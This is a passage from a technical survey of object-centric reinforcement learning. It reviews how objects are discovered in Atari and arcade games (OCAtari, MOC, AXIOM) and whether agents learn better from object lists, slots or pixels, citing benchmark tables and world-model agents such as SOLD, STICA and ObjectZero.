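On this evidence, an agent's designer has more reason to want a code that is informative and robust to the expected shift than one that scores well on disentanglement. Separating particular properties can still help with specific tasks. *iSEE* (2026) splits each object's slot into appearance and position so that a model can follow the object while it is hidden and recognise it when it reappears. The split improved recognition when the input features did not already encode position, but worsened it when they did. It also let a planner reach its goal by gradient descent, using the separated code as the action. But the model cannot follow an object if the slot lost it before the occlusion began, and a slot can still switch to a similar-looking object while its own is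 hidden.

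## How reliably are objects found in video games?

SPACE, the grid model with a separate background, reached an F-score of only 0.2% on the objects that matter in the Atari game Pong, partly because they are small. Objects in Atari games otherwise look easy to find, because they are drawn in a few fixed colours and, in many games, move across a still background.

### How little a missing ball costs

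The ball in Pong covers about 8 of the 33,600 pixels on a 210-by-160 screen, or 0.02%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and leaving out the ball causes a squared error of 0.25 at each of its pixels, the reconstruction loss rises by $8\times0.25/33{,}600\approx0.00006$. An error of two brightness levels out of 255 at every pixel would raise the loss by about the same amount, and no player would see it. A network can therefore reduce its loss as much by making the background slightly more accurate as by drawing the ball.

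Shrinking the frame makes this worse, because at 128 by 128 pixels the ball covers only about four pixels. When Delfosse and colleagues trained Slot Attention on Atari frames of this size, its masks had 32 by 32 cells, so the ball filled about a quarter of one cell. Newer slot models still have trouble with small objects. Seong and colleagues found that SRL sometimes fails to give extremely small objects their own slots in the synthetic MOVi-C videos.

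World models that predict whole frames can lose the ball too. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced five agents that learn partly inside a world model. When a separately trained policy played inside the frozen world models, all five models made visible errors, such as balls that vanished or bounced wrongly. New policies trained entirely inside the frozen models did far worse in the real game than the original agents. With DIAMOND, the original agent scored 19.7 and the new policy scored −9.6. With STORM, the scores were 18.7 and −21, the lowest possible.

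Lu and colleagues suspected that the ball received too little weight in training, so they added a loss that averages over the ball's pixels alone:

$$L_{\text{ball}}=\frac{\sum_p m_p(x_p-\hat x_p)^2}{\sum_p m_p}.$$

Here $m_p$ is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. In the example above, a missing ball now adds 0.25 to the loss instead of 0.00006, whatever its size. In a controlled comparison, this loss raised the scores of policies trained inside four of the five models by 6 to 12 points. STORM stayed at −21, because its main fault was that it responded poorly to actions. The best average was only −1.0, so the ball's low weight explains only part of the problem. The method also isn't unsupervised discovery, because the researchers chose the ball and got its masks from a pretrained segmenter.

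Even tiny objects can remain detectable. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026), a simple probe on a frozen video encoder detected a ball with perfect accuracy down to 4 pixels. But the model's predictor almost always lost track of the ball once a box closed over it.

### Reading the answers from the console's memory

Scoring a detector requires the true positions of objects in thousands of frames. An Atari 2600 game has to store the positions of its moving objects in the console's working memory, which is only 128 bytes. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) worked out how to read these positions from memory for 44 games.

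The researchers began with colour filters that find each kind of object on the screen. In Pong, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the score, so the filter also checks position. The researchers then looked for bytes in the game's memory that changed along with each object's properties while agents played. They also changed single bytes to see what happened on the screen. Some positions took more decoding. Riverraid, for example, stores positions as places in a grid plus offsets.

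The result lists each object's category, position, size and colour. Reading this information from memory is about 50 times faster than filtering colours, and also tracks the ghosts in Ms. Pacman while they blink out of view. On seven games, the two methods agreed with an average F-score of 93.9%, counting objects as matched if their centres were within five pixels. Some of the disagreement comes from objects that are in memory but not visible, so a detector that misses them is not necessarily wrong.

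The list also depends on what counts as an object, so a model could match it perfectly and still lack something an agent needs. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues include small things that the player can interact with, which leaves out the maze in Ms. Pacman. *Frog Soup* (2025) points out that the list for Frogger similarly omits the boundary between road and river and the five home bases that the frog has to reach.

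### Training on motion and continuity

To reduce both missed objects and poor codes, Delfosse and colleagues added two losses and called the combination Motion and Object Continuity (MOC).

The motion loss addresses missed objects. Although they describe their method as a simple form of optical flow, it is closer to background subtraction. They take the most common value of each pixel over many frames as the background, and mark whatever differs from it as a possible object. For SPACE, the loss compares the model's output with these marks, which carry hats in the formula:

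$$L_{\text{M}}=100\sum_p(\alpha_p-\hat\alpha_p)^2+1{,}000\sum_i(z^i_{\text{pres}}-\hat z^i_{\text{pres}})^2+10{,}000\,L_{\text{where}}.$$

The first term compares the foreground at each pixel $p$, and the second compares the presence of an object in each grid cell $i$. $L_{\text{where}}$ is the squared error in the position and size of objects. For Slot Attention, the method pairs each marked region with the slot that fits it best, then trains that slot's mask to reproduce the region.

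The continuity loss addresses poor codes. It compares the code $e^i_t$ of every object in one frame with every code in the next:

$$L_{\text{OC}}=\sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}\cos(e^i_t,e^j_{t+1}).$$

The weight $\lambda_{ij}$ is −5 if object $j$ is both the nearest to $i$ and the most similar to it, and 1 otherwise. If the ball's code has a similarity of 0.9 with the ball in the next frame and 0.4 with a paddle, the ball contributes $-5\times0.9+0.4=-4.1$ to the loss. Training lowers this number by making the two ball codes more alike and the ball and paddle codes less alike. Requiring position and appearance to agree helps prevent linking the wrong objects.

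Early in training, the motion loss gets most of the weight. As SPACE's boxes come to match the marked regions, the weight shifts to the continuity loss, because a code for a badly located object is of little use. Once trained, the model can process single frames.

### How much detection improved

Across eight games, MOC raised SPACE's mean F-score from 38% to 85%. The table gives the percentage scores for objects that matter in play. The last column shows the share of frames in which SPACE with MOC found the right number of objects.

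| Game | SPACE | SPACE with MOC | Background subtraction alone | Right number of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Raid | 51.3 | 91.5 | 85.4 | 67.4 |
| Boxing | 58.8 | 92.1 | 92.9 | 77.1 |
| Carnival | 51.6 | 93.0 | 94.6 | 41.3 |
| Ms. Pacman | 0.5 | 91.5 | 98.7 | 55.5 |
| Pong | 0.2 | 92.8 | 98.8 | 66.7 |
| Riverraid | 65.0 | 69.1 | 63.9 | 32.1 |
| Space Invaders | 86.5 | 87.2 | 90.8 | 11.1 |
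| Tennis | 0.0 | 62.6 | 80.6 | 32.6 |

Background subtraction alone did better than the trained network on six of the eight games, so most of the discovery happens before the network is involved. The network learns to reproduce the results of background subtraction and sometimes improves on them, as it did in Air Raid and Riverraid. The method depends on a still background, but Riverraid scrolls, and the background in Tennis changes when the players switch sides.

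SPACE may still be able to represent these games despite its scores near zero. Delfosse and colleagues report that the ten-game model from SPACE's designers handled Ms. Pacman, though the designers found no settings that worked for these games one at a time. Riverraid's scores are also uncertain because some of its labels are wrong. In a check against 16 hand-labelled frames, fewer than half of the objects labelled as fuel in that game were fuel.

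MOC raised Slot Attention's ARI from 4% to 95%, but this score is a poor measure of how well small objects are found. *Motion-Refined DINOSAUR for Unsupervised Multi-Object Discovery* (2025) notes that pixel-based ARI favours large ones. Suppose Pong's foreground is two paddles of 64 pixels each and a ball of 8. A model that always merges the ball with one of the paddles would still score 89%.

### Whether the codes improved

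The researchers tested the codes by clustering them and comparing the clusters with the true object classes, such as ball and paddle. They used adjusted mutual information, which averages 0% for random clusters and is 100% for a perfect match. MOC raised the score from 26% to 69% for SPACE and from 16% to 37% for Slot Attention.

A linear classifier trained on one labelled example per class reached 65% accuracy with SPACE and MOC, 3.5 times its accuracy with plain SPACE. That ratio probably overstates the improvement, because plain SPACE's average includes zeros for Carnival and Space Invaders, even though it detected objects in both games. A fairer test of the continuity loss compares full MOC with the motion loss alone, which gave 48%. This 17-point gap shrank to 5 points with 64 examples per class, so continuity helps most when labels are scarce.

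The continuity loss hardly affected detection in most games, but in Pong it lowered the F-score from 97.6% to 92.8%. Better detection and better codes therefore don't always go together. Singh and colleagues found something similar on photographs, where FT-DINOSAUR, a leading model for object discovery, did worse on general questions about images than DINOSAURv2, a related model with a frozen encoder.

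### Playing with discovered positions

Delfosse and colleagues then tested whether the detections were accurate enough for a policy to play the games. They trained policies on perfect object positions from the console's memory, then replaced these with SPACE's detections without retraining the policies. A classifier trained on 16 labelled examples per class identified the objects for the policy, so the complete system used some labels. The test covered Boxing and Pong, in each of which the number of objects is fixed.

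| Source of positions | Boxing | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | −0.5 | −21 |
| SPACE | −3.5 | −21 |
| SPACE with the motion loss only | 4.7 | −16 |
| SPACE with MOC | 8.4 | −11 |
| Console memory | 36 | 20 |
| Human player, for comparison | 4.3 | 9.3 |

MOC clearly helped, but the policies still lost most of the performance they could achieve with perfect object positions. Results also varied widely between the five training runs, which the averages don't show. In Pong, the best run with MOC averaged 4.8, while three runs scored −18 or worse.

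A detector with an F-score above 90% can still lead to poor play because the F-score counts objects separately, while a Pong policy needs both paddles and the ball in the same frame. If a detector found each of the three 93% of the time, independently, it would find all of them in only about 80% of frames. SPACE with MOC got the number of objects right in just two thirds of Pong frames, and even when the number is right, the detector may have missed a real object and reported a false one.

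The score also doesn't penalise small position errors that matter in play. A detection counts as correct if it is within about 2.2 pixels of the ball's centre on the original screen. Suppose a policy estimates the ball's speed from two consecutive frames, and the detected height is one pixel too low in the first and one pixel too high in the second. The speed estimate is then off by two pixels per frame. After 20 frames, this puts the predicted height off by 40 pixels, more than twice the height of a paddle, so the policy may miss the ball and lose a point.

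Errors in naming objects add to this. With the motion loss alone, SPACE had an F-score of 97.6% in Pong, but the classifier identified the objects correctly only 85% of the time. If the ball is labelled as a paddle, the policy will move to the wrong place. With the continuity loss, the classifier was 99% accurate. This may be why play was better (−11 rather than −16) despite worse detection, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

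Some of the loss comes from the test itself. The policies were trained only on perfect object positions, never on data with missing or misplaced objects. The researchers also did not smooth the detections over time, for example with a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. Smoothing, or training on imperfect detections, might recover some of the loss.

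### AXIOM and its growing list of objects

*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) builds an agent from four mixture models, which explain data as coming from a limited number of components. It uses neither neural networks nor the averaged reconstruction loss.

The *slot mixture model* finds the objects by treating every pixel as five numbers, three for colour and two for position. It represents each object as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in this five-dimensional space. The Gaussian's centre gives the object's colour and position, and its spread gives the object's width and height. Each pixel belongs to one Gaussian.

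The other three models describe what the objects do:

- The *identity mixture model* sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so that what AXIOM learns about one object applies to others of its type.
- The *transition mixture model* holds a set of simple motions, such as falling or sliding. Each is a linear rule, $x_t=Dx_{t-1}+b$, and all objects share the same set.
- The *recurrent mixture model* predicts the reward and which motion comes next. It uses the object's own state, the action, and the type and distance of the nearest other object.

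AXIOM starts small and adds components as it needs them, up to a fixed maximum. For a new piece of data $y$, it finds the existing component that fits best and adds a new one if the fit falls below

$$\tau=\log p_0(y)+\log\alpha,$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the probability density of $y$ under an empty component and $\alpha$ sets how readily the model grows. Suppose a white pixel has a log-density of −40 under the blue background and −5 under an empty component, and $\alpha=0.1$. The threshold is then about −7.3, so AXIOM creates a new slot. The size of the rest of the image plays no part in this comparison, so a tiny ball is not at the disadvantage it has in an averaged loss.

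Every 500 frames, AXIOM also tries to merge components of the recurrent model. For example, it might have recorded several events in which the ball hit the bottom of the screen and the agent lost points. Merging them gives a general rule that covers places where the ball has not yet landed. AXIOM chooses its actions by simulating different action sequences and favouring those it predicts will bring reward or new information.

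Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten new games, with 10,000 steps of experience in each. They compared it with BBF, which learns action values directly from pixels, and DreamerV3, which trains a policy inside a learned world model. The scores are total rewards over all 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
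| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had the highest average score in six games and tied for the highest in two. Heins and colleagues describe it as at least on par with the other agents in every game, but its averages on Cross and Drive were lower than those of BBF and DreamerV3. Without the bonus for new information, it scored −7 on Cross and −32 on Drive, better than both, so exploration was probably part of the problem. AXIOM also updated its model in 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3, though planning took another 252 to 534 milliseconds. In games where the deep agents had learned almost nothing after 10,000 steps, they improved with more experience, so AXIOM's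 advantage is how quickly it learns.

These results are better evidence that AXIOM can use objects than that it can find them. Every object in the ten games is a shape of a single colour, which one Gaussian describes well, and the researchers kept the graphics simple to concentrate on motion and control. A figure with a red shirt and blue trousers would probably take two slots. When they changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM treated the objects as new types and had to relearn how they behave, though it could avoid this if set in advance to identify objects by shape. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) notes that AXIOM's assumption of simple, piecewise linear motion also suits arcade games. Heins and colleagues built in these assumptions by hand and left Atari and Minecraft to future work.

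### Beyond eight Atari games

The most detailed detection scores for games still come from eight Atari games and two models from 2020. Later work mostly reports other measures. In *Dyn-O*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained object-centric world models on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and predicted future frames more accurately than DreamerV3. Accurate prediction suggests that the slots hold useful information, but it doesn't measure how many objects they find. Dyn-O also learned its slots with help from a pretrained segmenter. *See, Symbolize, Act* (2026) scores detection on 100 frames per game, but its objects are named by vision-language models trained on large amounts of text and images.

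Comparable scores for 3D games are hard to find. The method behind MOC's gains subtracts a fixed background, so it would not carry over directly to these games. In a first-person game, for example, every pixel can change when the player turns.

Rare objects are a further problem in Crafter, a 2D survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. *Object-Category Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained SPACE on Crafter images that averaged 46.5 patches of grass but only 0.0025 diamonds, or one diamond per 400 images. Collecting a diamond is one of the game's goals, yet a detector that missed every diamond would have almost the same reconstruction loss and overall F-score as one that found them all.

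## Do agents learn better from objects than from pixels?

Detection errors greatly reduce agents' performance, so a fair test of objects as input starts by giving agents perfect object lists. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on 13 Atari games, reading each object's type, position and velocity from the console's memory. A transformer given these lists did worse than an ordinary network given pixels.

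### Perfect lists can lose to pixels

To compare games with different scoring, Derstroff and colleagues used the human-normalised score,

$$\frac{\text{agent's score}-\text{random score}}{\text{human score}-\text{random score}},$$

which is 0 for random play and 1 for a human player. Each agent trained five times per game, for 10 million steps each time. The overall figure is an interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest.

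The plain network in the table is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which takes the objects as one list of numbers in a fixed order, while the transformer treats them as a set. All five agents learned with the same algorithm, PPO. The last two columns show how much of its score each agent lost, without retraining, when the researchers shifted the whole picture or changed the game itself.

| Agent | Positions measured from | Score | Loss, picture shifted | Loss, game changed |
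|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel network | – | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |
| Plain network | Corner of the screen | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Plain network | Player | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| Transformer | Corner of the screen | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer | Player | 1.10 | 1% | 4% |

The two agents that received exact object positions scored below the pixel agent when the positions were in screen coordinates, and above it when they were relative to the player.

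### Measuring from the player

The change is a subtraction. One object serves as the anchor, usually the one the player controls. If object $i$ has position $p^i$ and velocity $v^i$, and the anchor has $p^{\psi}$ and $v^{\psi}$, the agent receives

$$\Delta p^i=R\,(p^i-p^{\psi}),\qquad \Delta v^i=R\,(v^i-v^{\psi}).$$

The matrix $R$ rotates the scene so that the anchor always faces the same way. Figures in Atari games have no meaningful heading, so $R$ does nothing there.

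In Asterix, the player runs along horizontal rows and collects objects such as cauldrons. If positions are written as (row, place along the row), a cauldron at (1, 5) has position (0, 5) relative to Asterix at (1, 0), and so does a cauldron at (3, 9) when Asterix is at (3, 4). The right move is the same in both cases, but an agent that uses screen coordinates gets two different inputs and has to learn from experience that they call for the same move.

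Subtracting the player's position from each object's position gives the agent no new information. The differences between the objects' positions stay the same, and the agent can no longer tell where the player is on the screen. The gain must therefore come from the input being easier to learn from.

Part of the explanation might be that relative coordinates cancel any shift of the whole scene. Derstroff and colleagues tested this in a small game called Tag, in which the player has 500 steps to catch a moving target as often as possible among five distractors. They trained the transformer with four different anchors. Subtracting the position of a fixed landmark cancels shifts as well as subtracting the player's position.

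| Anchor in Tag | Catches |
|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 |
| Target | 20.7 |
| Fixed landmark | 1.4 |
| A distractor | 0.7 |
| None (screen coordinates) | 1.8 |

Using the player as the anchor made the task learnable because it gave the agent its relation to the target, which is what it has to act on. Cancelling shifts does not explain the improvement, since the landmark also cancels them and did not help. With the player as anchor, an agent trained only with five distractors caught about as many targets when there were ten.

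A person has to choose the anchor for each game, and a bad choice removes the benefit. In a simulated game of table football, where each side controls many figures, the researchers measured positions from the ball. Their agent conceded only 73 of 50,000 goals when it played against the same transformer using absolute coordinates.

The object agent's lead in the Atari averages comes from large wins in a few games. In Asterix, it scored about 214,000, against 2,800 for the pixel agent and 10,800 for the transformer with screen coordinates. The pixel agent had a higher mean score than the best object agent in eight of the 13 games, including Ms. Pacman (3,907 against 2,449) and Space Invaders (735 against 513). The 0.54 may also understate how well agents can learn from screen coordinates. In Boxing, that transformer averaged −11 while the plain network reached 93 from the same coordinates,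 and the researchers used standard training settings without tuning them for each agent.

### Following the wrong paddle

An agent can score perfectly in Pong while barely using the ball's position. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can learn to copy the opponent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered this with agents whose decisions pass through a layer of readable concepts, including properties of objects and relations between them. A person can inspect these concepts and revise the policy, which is how the researchers corrected the problem. Nobody had noticed it before, presumably because both paddles' movements are always correlated with the ball's in the ordinary game.

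*HackAtari* (2024) provides games that do separate them. It changes Atari games by overwriting the console's memory during play. Pong, for example, stores the opponent's position in two memory cells, and overwriting one of them changes how the opponent moves. Other modifications recolour the cars in Freeway or change the rules. In "Lazy Enemy" Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should not make the game harder, since the agent still only has to return the ball.

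*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on the normal game with several kinds of input and tested them on the altered versions. An object mask keeps the original picture inside the objects' boxes and blacks out everything else. A binary mask shows only the boxes, in white. Scores can range from −21 to 21.

| Input | Normal Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
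|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4.4 | – |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The agent with the explicit object list did worst. A list does not mark which object matters, and it makes the opponent's height as easy to read as the ball's. In the 2026 study by Derstroff and colleagues, the scores of agents with screen coordinates also fell when the opponent disappeared, from 18 to about −20. Their agents with relative coordinates kept their scores, and so did their pixel agent, at 17. Pixel agents evidently differ in how much they depend on the opponent.

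Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues had argued that fixing the problem requires a symbolic description of the scene. Blüml and colleagues dispute this because their masked pictures contain no symbols. They suggest that masking and the convolutional network's tendency to relate nearby things combine to draw the agent to the ball, because the ball touches the paddle. This doesn't fully explain why blacking out the background should matter so much, since the agent with ordinary pixels had the same kind of network and Pong's background is already nearly plain.

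Masks can also remove something the agent needs. In Riverraid, the masked images leave out the river. Agents with object masks scored about as well as the pixel agent in the normal game (7,939 against 7,849), but after a modification changed the river's course, they scored 2,904 and the pixel agent scored 6,689. In the 2026 study, a new maze in Ms. Pacman reduced the best object agent's score from 2,449 to 214. The object lists do not include the maze, but the pixel agent, which sees it, also fell from 3,907 to 466. The average loss of 4% for relative coordinates does not reflect this failure, because an interquartile mean excludes the worst results.

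### A benchmark for discovered objects

Perfect object lists show what an agent could gain, but in practice the objects must be discovered from raw images. In 2023, Yoon and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether discovered objects provide that gain. The benchmark is now partly dated because its slot encoders, IODINE, Slot Attention and SLATE, all learned by reconstructing images of its simple scenes. It remains one of the most careful comparisons because the scenes are simple enough for the encoders to segment well, so poor segmentation cannot explain most failures.

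The benchmark has five tasks:

- **Object goal.** Reach the blue square without touching another shape, as in the earlier example of reinforcement learning.
- **Object interaction.** Push the blue square into a corner. The agent cannot push two objects at once, so it has to plan a path around the others.
- **Object comparison.** Reach the one object that has no duplicate on the screen.
- **Property comparison.** Reach the one object whose colour or shape is unique.
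- **Object reaching.** Touch a blue block with a robot finger before touching any other block, in a 3D scene.

Yoon and colleagues compared encoders that represent an image as a single vector, a grid of vectors or a set of slots. Some encoders learned from the reward along with the policy, while others were trained beforehand, using a million random scenes for the 2D tasks. A transformer combined the slots or grid cells into one vector for the policy. Every agent learned for 2 million steps. The table shows the final success rates for the four 2D tasks, averaged over three runs.

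| Encoder | Form of the code | Goal | Interaction | Object comparison | Property comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True object states | List of objects | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SLATE, pretrained | Slots | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Slot Attention, pretrained | Slots | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| IODINE, pretrained | Slots | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network, trained on reward | Single vector | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
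| Autoencoder, pretrained | Single vector | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Convolutional network, trained on reward | Grid | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Masked autoencoder, pretrained | Grid | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

On the first two tasks, an ordinary convolutional network that learned from reward did as well as an agent with the best slots. But on the comparison tasks, the agent with SLATE's slots found the odd one out almost every time, while the convolutional network scored 0.23, about what choosing at random among the four objects would give.

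In the goal task, the target is always a blue square, so a network can learn to detect it. In the comparison tasks, the target changes every round, so the agent has to compare each object with all the others rather than detect a particular one. A grid of vectors, combined by the same kind of transformer, was not enough for this.

The number of objects also affected success in the goal task. With four objects, SLATE and the convolutional network both succeeded about 98% of the time, but with six, SLATE succeeded in 95% of rounds and the convolutional network in 75%. The pretrained autoencoder was almost perfect with one object and fell to 69% with three. Yoon and colleagues interpret this drop as an instance of the binding problem, the difficulty of representing which features belong to which object in a single vector.

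In the robot task, SLATE split some objects between slots and did not capture the finger well. Its agent still learned faster and reached a higher success rate than agents with an autoencoder, a convolutional network or the true states. Segmentation scores were a poor guide to success throughout. SLATE had the lowest FG-ARI of the four slot encoders and generally gave the best agents, although the four scores were so close, between 0.91 and 0.94, that their ranking means little.

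### Slots need something to compare them

The slots alone did not solve the comparison tasks. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the transformer between SLATE and the policy with an MLP, success on object comparison fell from 0.98 to 0.24, no better than chance. On object interaction it fell from 0.79 to 0.03. Only the goal task still had a high success rate, at 0.90.

This result mixes two effects. A transformer relates every slot to every other, which suits comparison, and unlike an MLP, it ignores the order of the slots. The blue square may be in slot 2 in one round and slot 5 in the next, so an MLP has to learn to recognise it in every slot. Deep Sets and a relation network help to separate the two effects because both ignore order, but Deep Sets processes each slot separately and adds up the results, while a relation network processes the slots in pairs.

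| Property comparison | Transformer | Deep Sets | Relation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True object states | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| SLATE | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Slot Attention, larger version | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

Ignoring order and comparing pairs each worked fairly well with the true states, but neither was enough with the slots. The transformer probably also has to extract colour and shape from slot codes that mix them, which is unnecessary with the true states.

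A transformer is not always the best policy network, though. On object interaction, agents given the true states succeeded in 80% of rounds with an MLP and 3% with a transformer. Slot Attention's 0% success rate on that task may therefore be due to a poor match between its codes and the policy network. Using Deep Sets raised the success rate of the larger version of Slot Attention from 5% to 27%. Yoon and colleagues suspect that SLATE did better because its decoder is a transformer, which may make its slots easier for another transformer to use.

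### New numbers and new colours

The agents with slots handled new numbers of objects well. They trained on comparisons among four objects and were then tested on three, five or six. With SLATE, the success rate stayed between 0.92 and 0.97. An agent given a list of true states did about as well, though its success rate fell to 0.87 with six objects. On the goal task, an agent with a convolutional network handled extra distractors as well as the agents with slots did. Its success rate fell from 0.96 with three distractors to 0.91 with five.

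New colours were harder. The comparison agents trained on blue and green objects, and the researchers then replaced one or both colours.

| Object comparison | Familiar colours | One new colour | Two new colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| True object states | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| SLATE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Slot Attention | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Slot Attention, larger version | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
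| Convolutional network | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Discovered slots outperformed the true states here because the true states encoded colour poorly, giving each colour an arbitrary number. An agent that has only received the numbers for blue and green cannot interpret the number for a third colour.

Even so, the success rate of SLATE's agent fell by about a third on a task whose rule, "find the odd one out", does not mention colour. Two further tests on property comparison suggest that the policy had learned a rule tied to the colours it trained on. In the first, Yoon and colleagues used two colours that the encoder had seen in its own training but the policy had not. The success rate was 0.57, no better than the 0.59 with colours that were new to both. In the second, an agent that learned the task with colours and shapes new to the encoder succeeded in at least 90% of rounds, so the encoder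 could represent the new objects. Separate codes made it possible to compare objects in general, but rewarding the agent on two colours did not teach it to do so.

### Four ways to plan with slots

The agents in that benchmark learned a policy directly from reward. Most recent work instead gives slots to agents with a world model, which use them to predict as well as to act. Four of these agents cover the main designs. Two train a policy on imagined sequences, as DreamerV3 does: the agent in *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) and STICA, from *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026). The other two choose actions by tree search: ObjectZero, from *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026), and COMET, from *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo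 Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026).

| Agent | Where the slots come from | What predicts the next slots | How the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLD | SAVi, pretrained on random play, then trained further | Transformer over past slots and actions | Policy trained on imagined sequences |
| STICA | Trained from scratch with the agent | Transformer over slots, actions and rewards | Policy trained on imagined sequences, with relevance weights |
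| ObjectZero | SLATE or DINOSAUR, frozen | Graph network over pairs of slots | Tree search |
| COMET | SLATE, DINOSAUR or SlotContrast, frozen | Transformer, with the action joined to every slot | Tree search, with relevance weights |

**SOLD** learns to predict the next slots in two ways at once. If $\hat Z_t$ stands for the predicted slots, $\hat o_t$ for the image drawn from them, and $e(o_t)$ for the slots that the encoder finds in the real image $o_t$, the loss is

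$$L=\sum_t\Big(\lVert \hat Z_t-e(o_t)\rVert^2+\lVert \hat o_t-o_t\rVert^2\Big).$$

During training, the model receives its own predictions as input, so it has to handle its own errors. The policy is then trained on imagined sequences of 15 steps.

Mosbach and colleagues tested SOLD on eight tasks with a simulated robot arm. The target is the red or reddest object in four tasks, and the object that differs in colour from the rest in the other four. They compared SOLD with DreamerV3; TD-MPC2, which plans with a model that does not reconstruct images; and a version of SOLD with an ordinary convolutional encoder. The numbers are success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

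| Task | SOLD | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD without slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red target, average of four tasks | 89.4 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 55.1 |
| Odd one out, reach it | 91.8 | 14.6 | 31.4 | 11.3 |
| Odd one out, push it | 80.6 | 70.0 | 12.2 | 10.5 |
| Odd one out, pick it up | 56.4 | 33.9 | 9.8 | 0.7 |
| Odd one out, average of four tasks | 74.6 | 33.1 | 17.3 | 6.9 |

As in the 2023 benchmark, slots made little difference when the agent could look for something red, but a very large difference when it had to compare objects. DreamerV3 was clearly better than SOLD at pushing and picking up a red target, scoring 97% on both tasks against SOLD's 83% and 86%. The last column probably exaggerates the value of slots, because the version tested there kept networks designed for sets of slots and did much worse than DreamerV3, whose single-vector design is well tested. DreamerV3 also scored 70%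 on pushing the odd one out, which shows that an agent without slots can sometimes learn to find it.

**STICA** needs no pretraining. It represents the unchanging part of the scene with a separate code that stays constant over time, which leaves the slots free for objects. Its policy also learns a relevance score $p_k$ between 0 and 1 for each slot. When making a decision, the policy multiplies the attention on slot $k$ by $p_k$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose the goal, an obstacle and the floor have attention weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and relevance scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05. The products are 0.27, 0.18 and 0.02, which rescale to 0.57, 0.38 and 0.04, so the floor has little effect on the decision. Nishimoto and Matsubara call these scores causal, but explain that they mean dependence between parts of the network, not cause and effect in the world.

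Nishimoto and Matsubara tested STICA in Safety Gym, a set of first-person 3D tasks in which the agent drives to a goal or a button among obstacles. Objects come in and out of view, which most earlier slot agents could not handle. STICA's average score over eight tasks was 12.4, against 10.2 for DreamerV3 and 8.4 for TWM, a transformer world model without slots. On the simplest task, which has few objects, DreamerV3 scored higher, with 19.1 against STICA's 13.6. Safety Gym also counts collisions and other failures, but Nishimoto and Matsubara compared only rewards.

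The paper's most useful experiment removed STICA's parts one at a time on two of the button tasks. Using slots only in the world model brought a marginal gain over TWM. Letting the policy and the value estimate work on separate slots brought a noticeable gain, and adding the relevance scores brought a further substantial one. Most of the benefit on these tasks therefore came from giving the decision networks access to separate objects, and only a small part came from better prediction. The choice of network after the slots also decided the results in the 2023 benchmark.

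### When the rest of the agent stays the same

**ObjectZero** comes close to a controlled comparison of slots with a single code for the whole image. Its designers started from EfficientZeroV2, a strong tree-search agent without slots, kept its code and most of its settings, and replaced its convolutional networks with slots and graph networks. Each slot's next state depends on itself, the action $a$, and a sum over its relations to all other slots:

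$$\hat s^i_{t+1}=\text{node}\Big(s^i_t,\;a_t,\;\sum_{j\neq i}\text{edge}(s^i_t,s^j_t,a_t)\Big).$$

The same two small networks process every slot and every pair, but computation grows with the square of the number of slots. Five slots have 20 ordered pairs, and 10 slots have 90.

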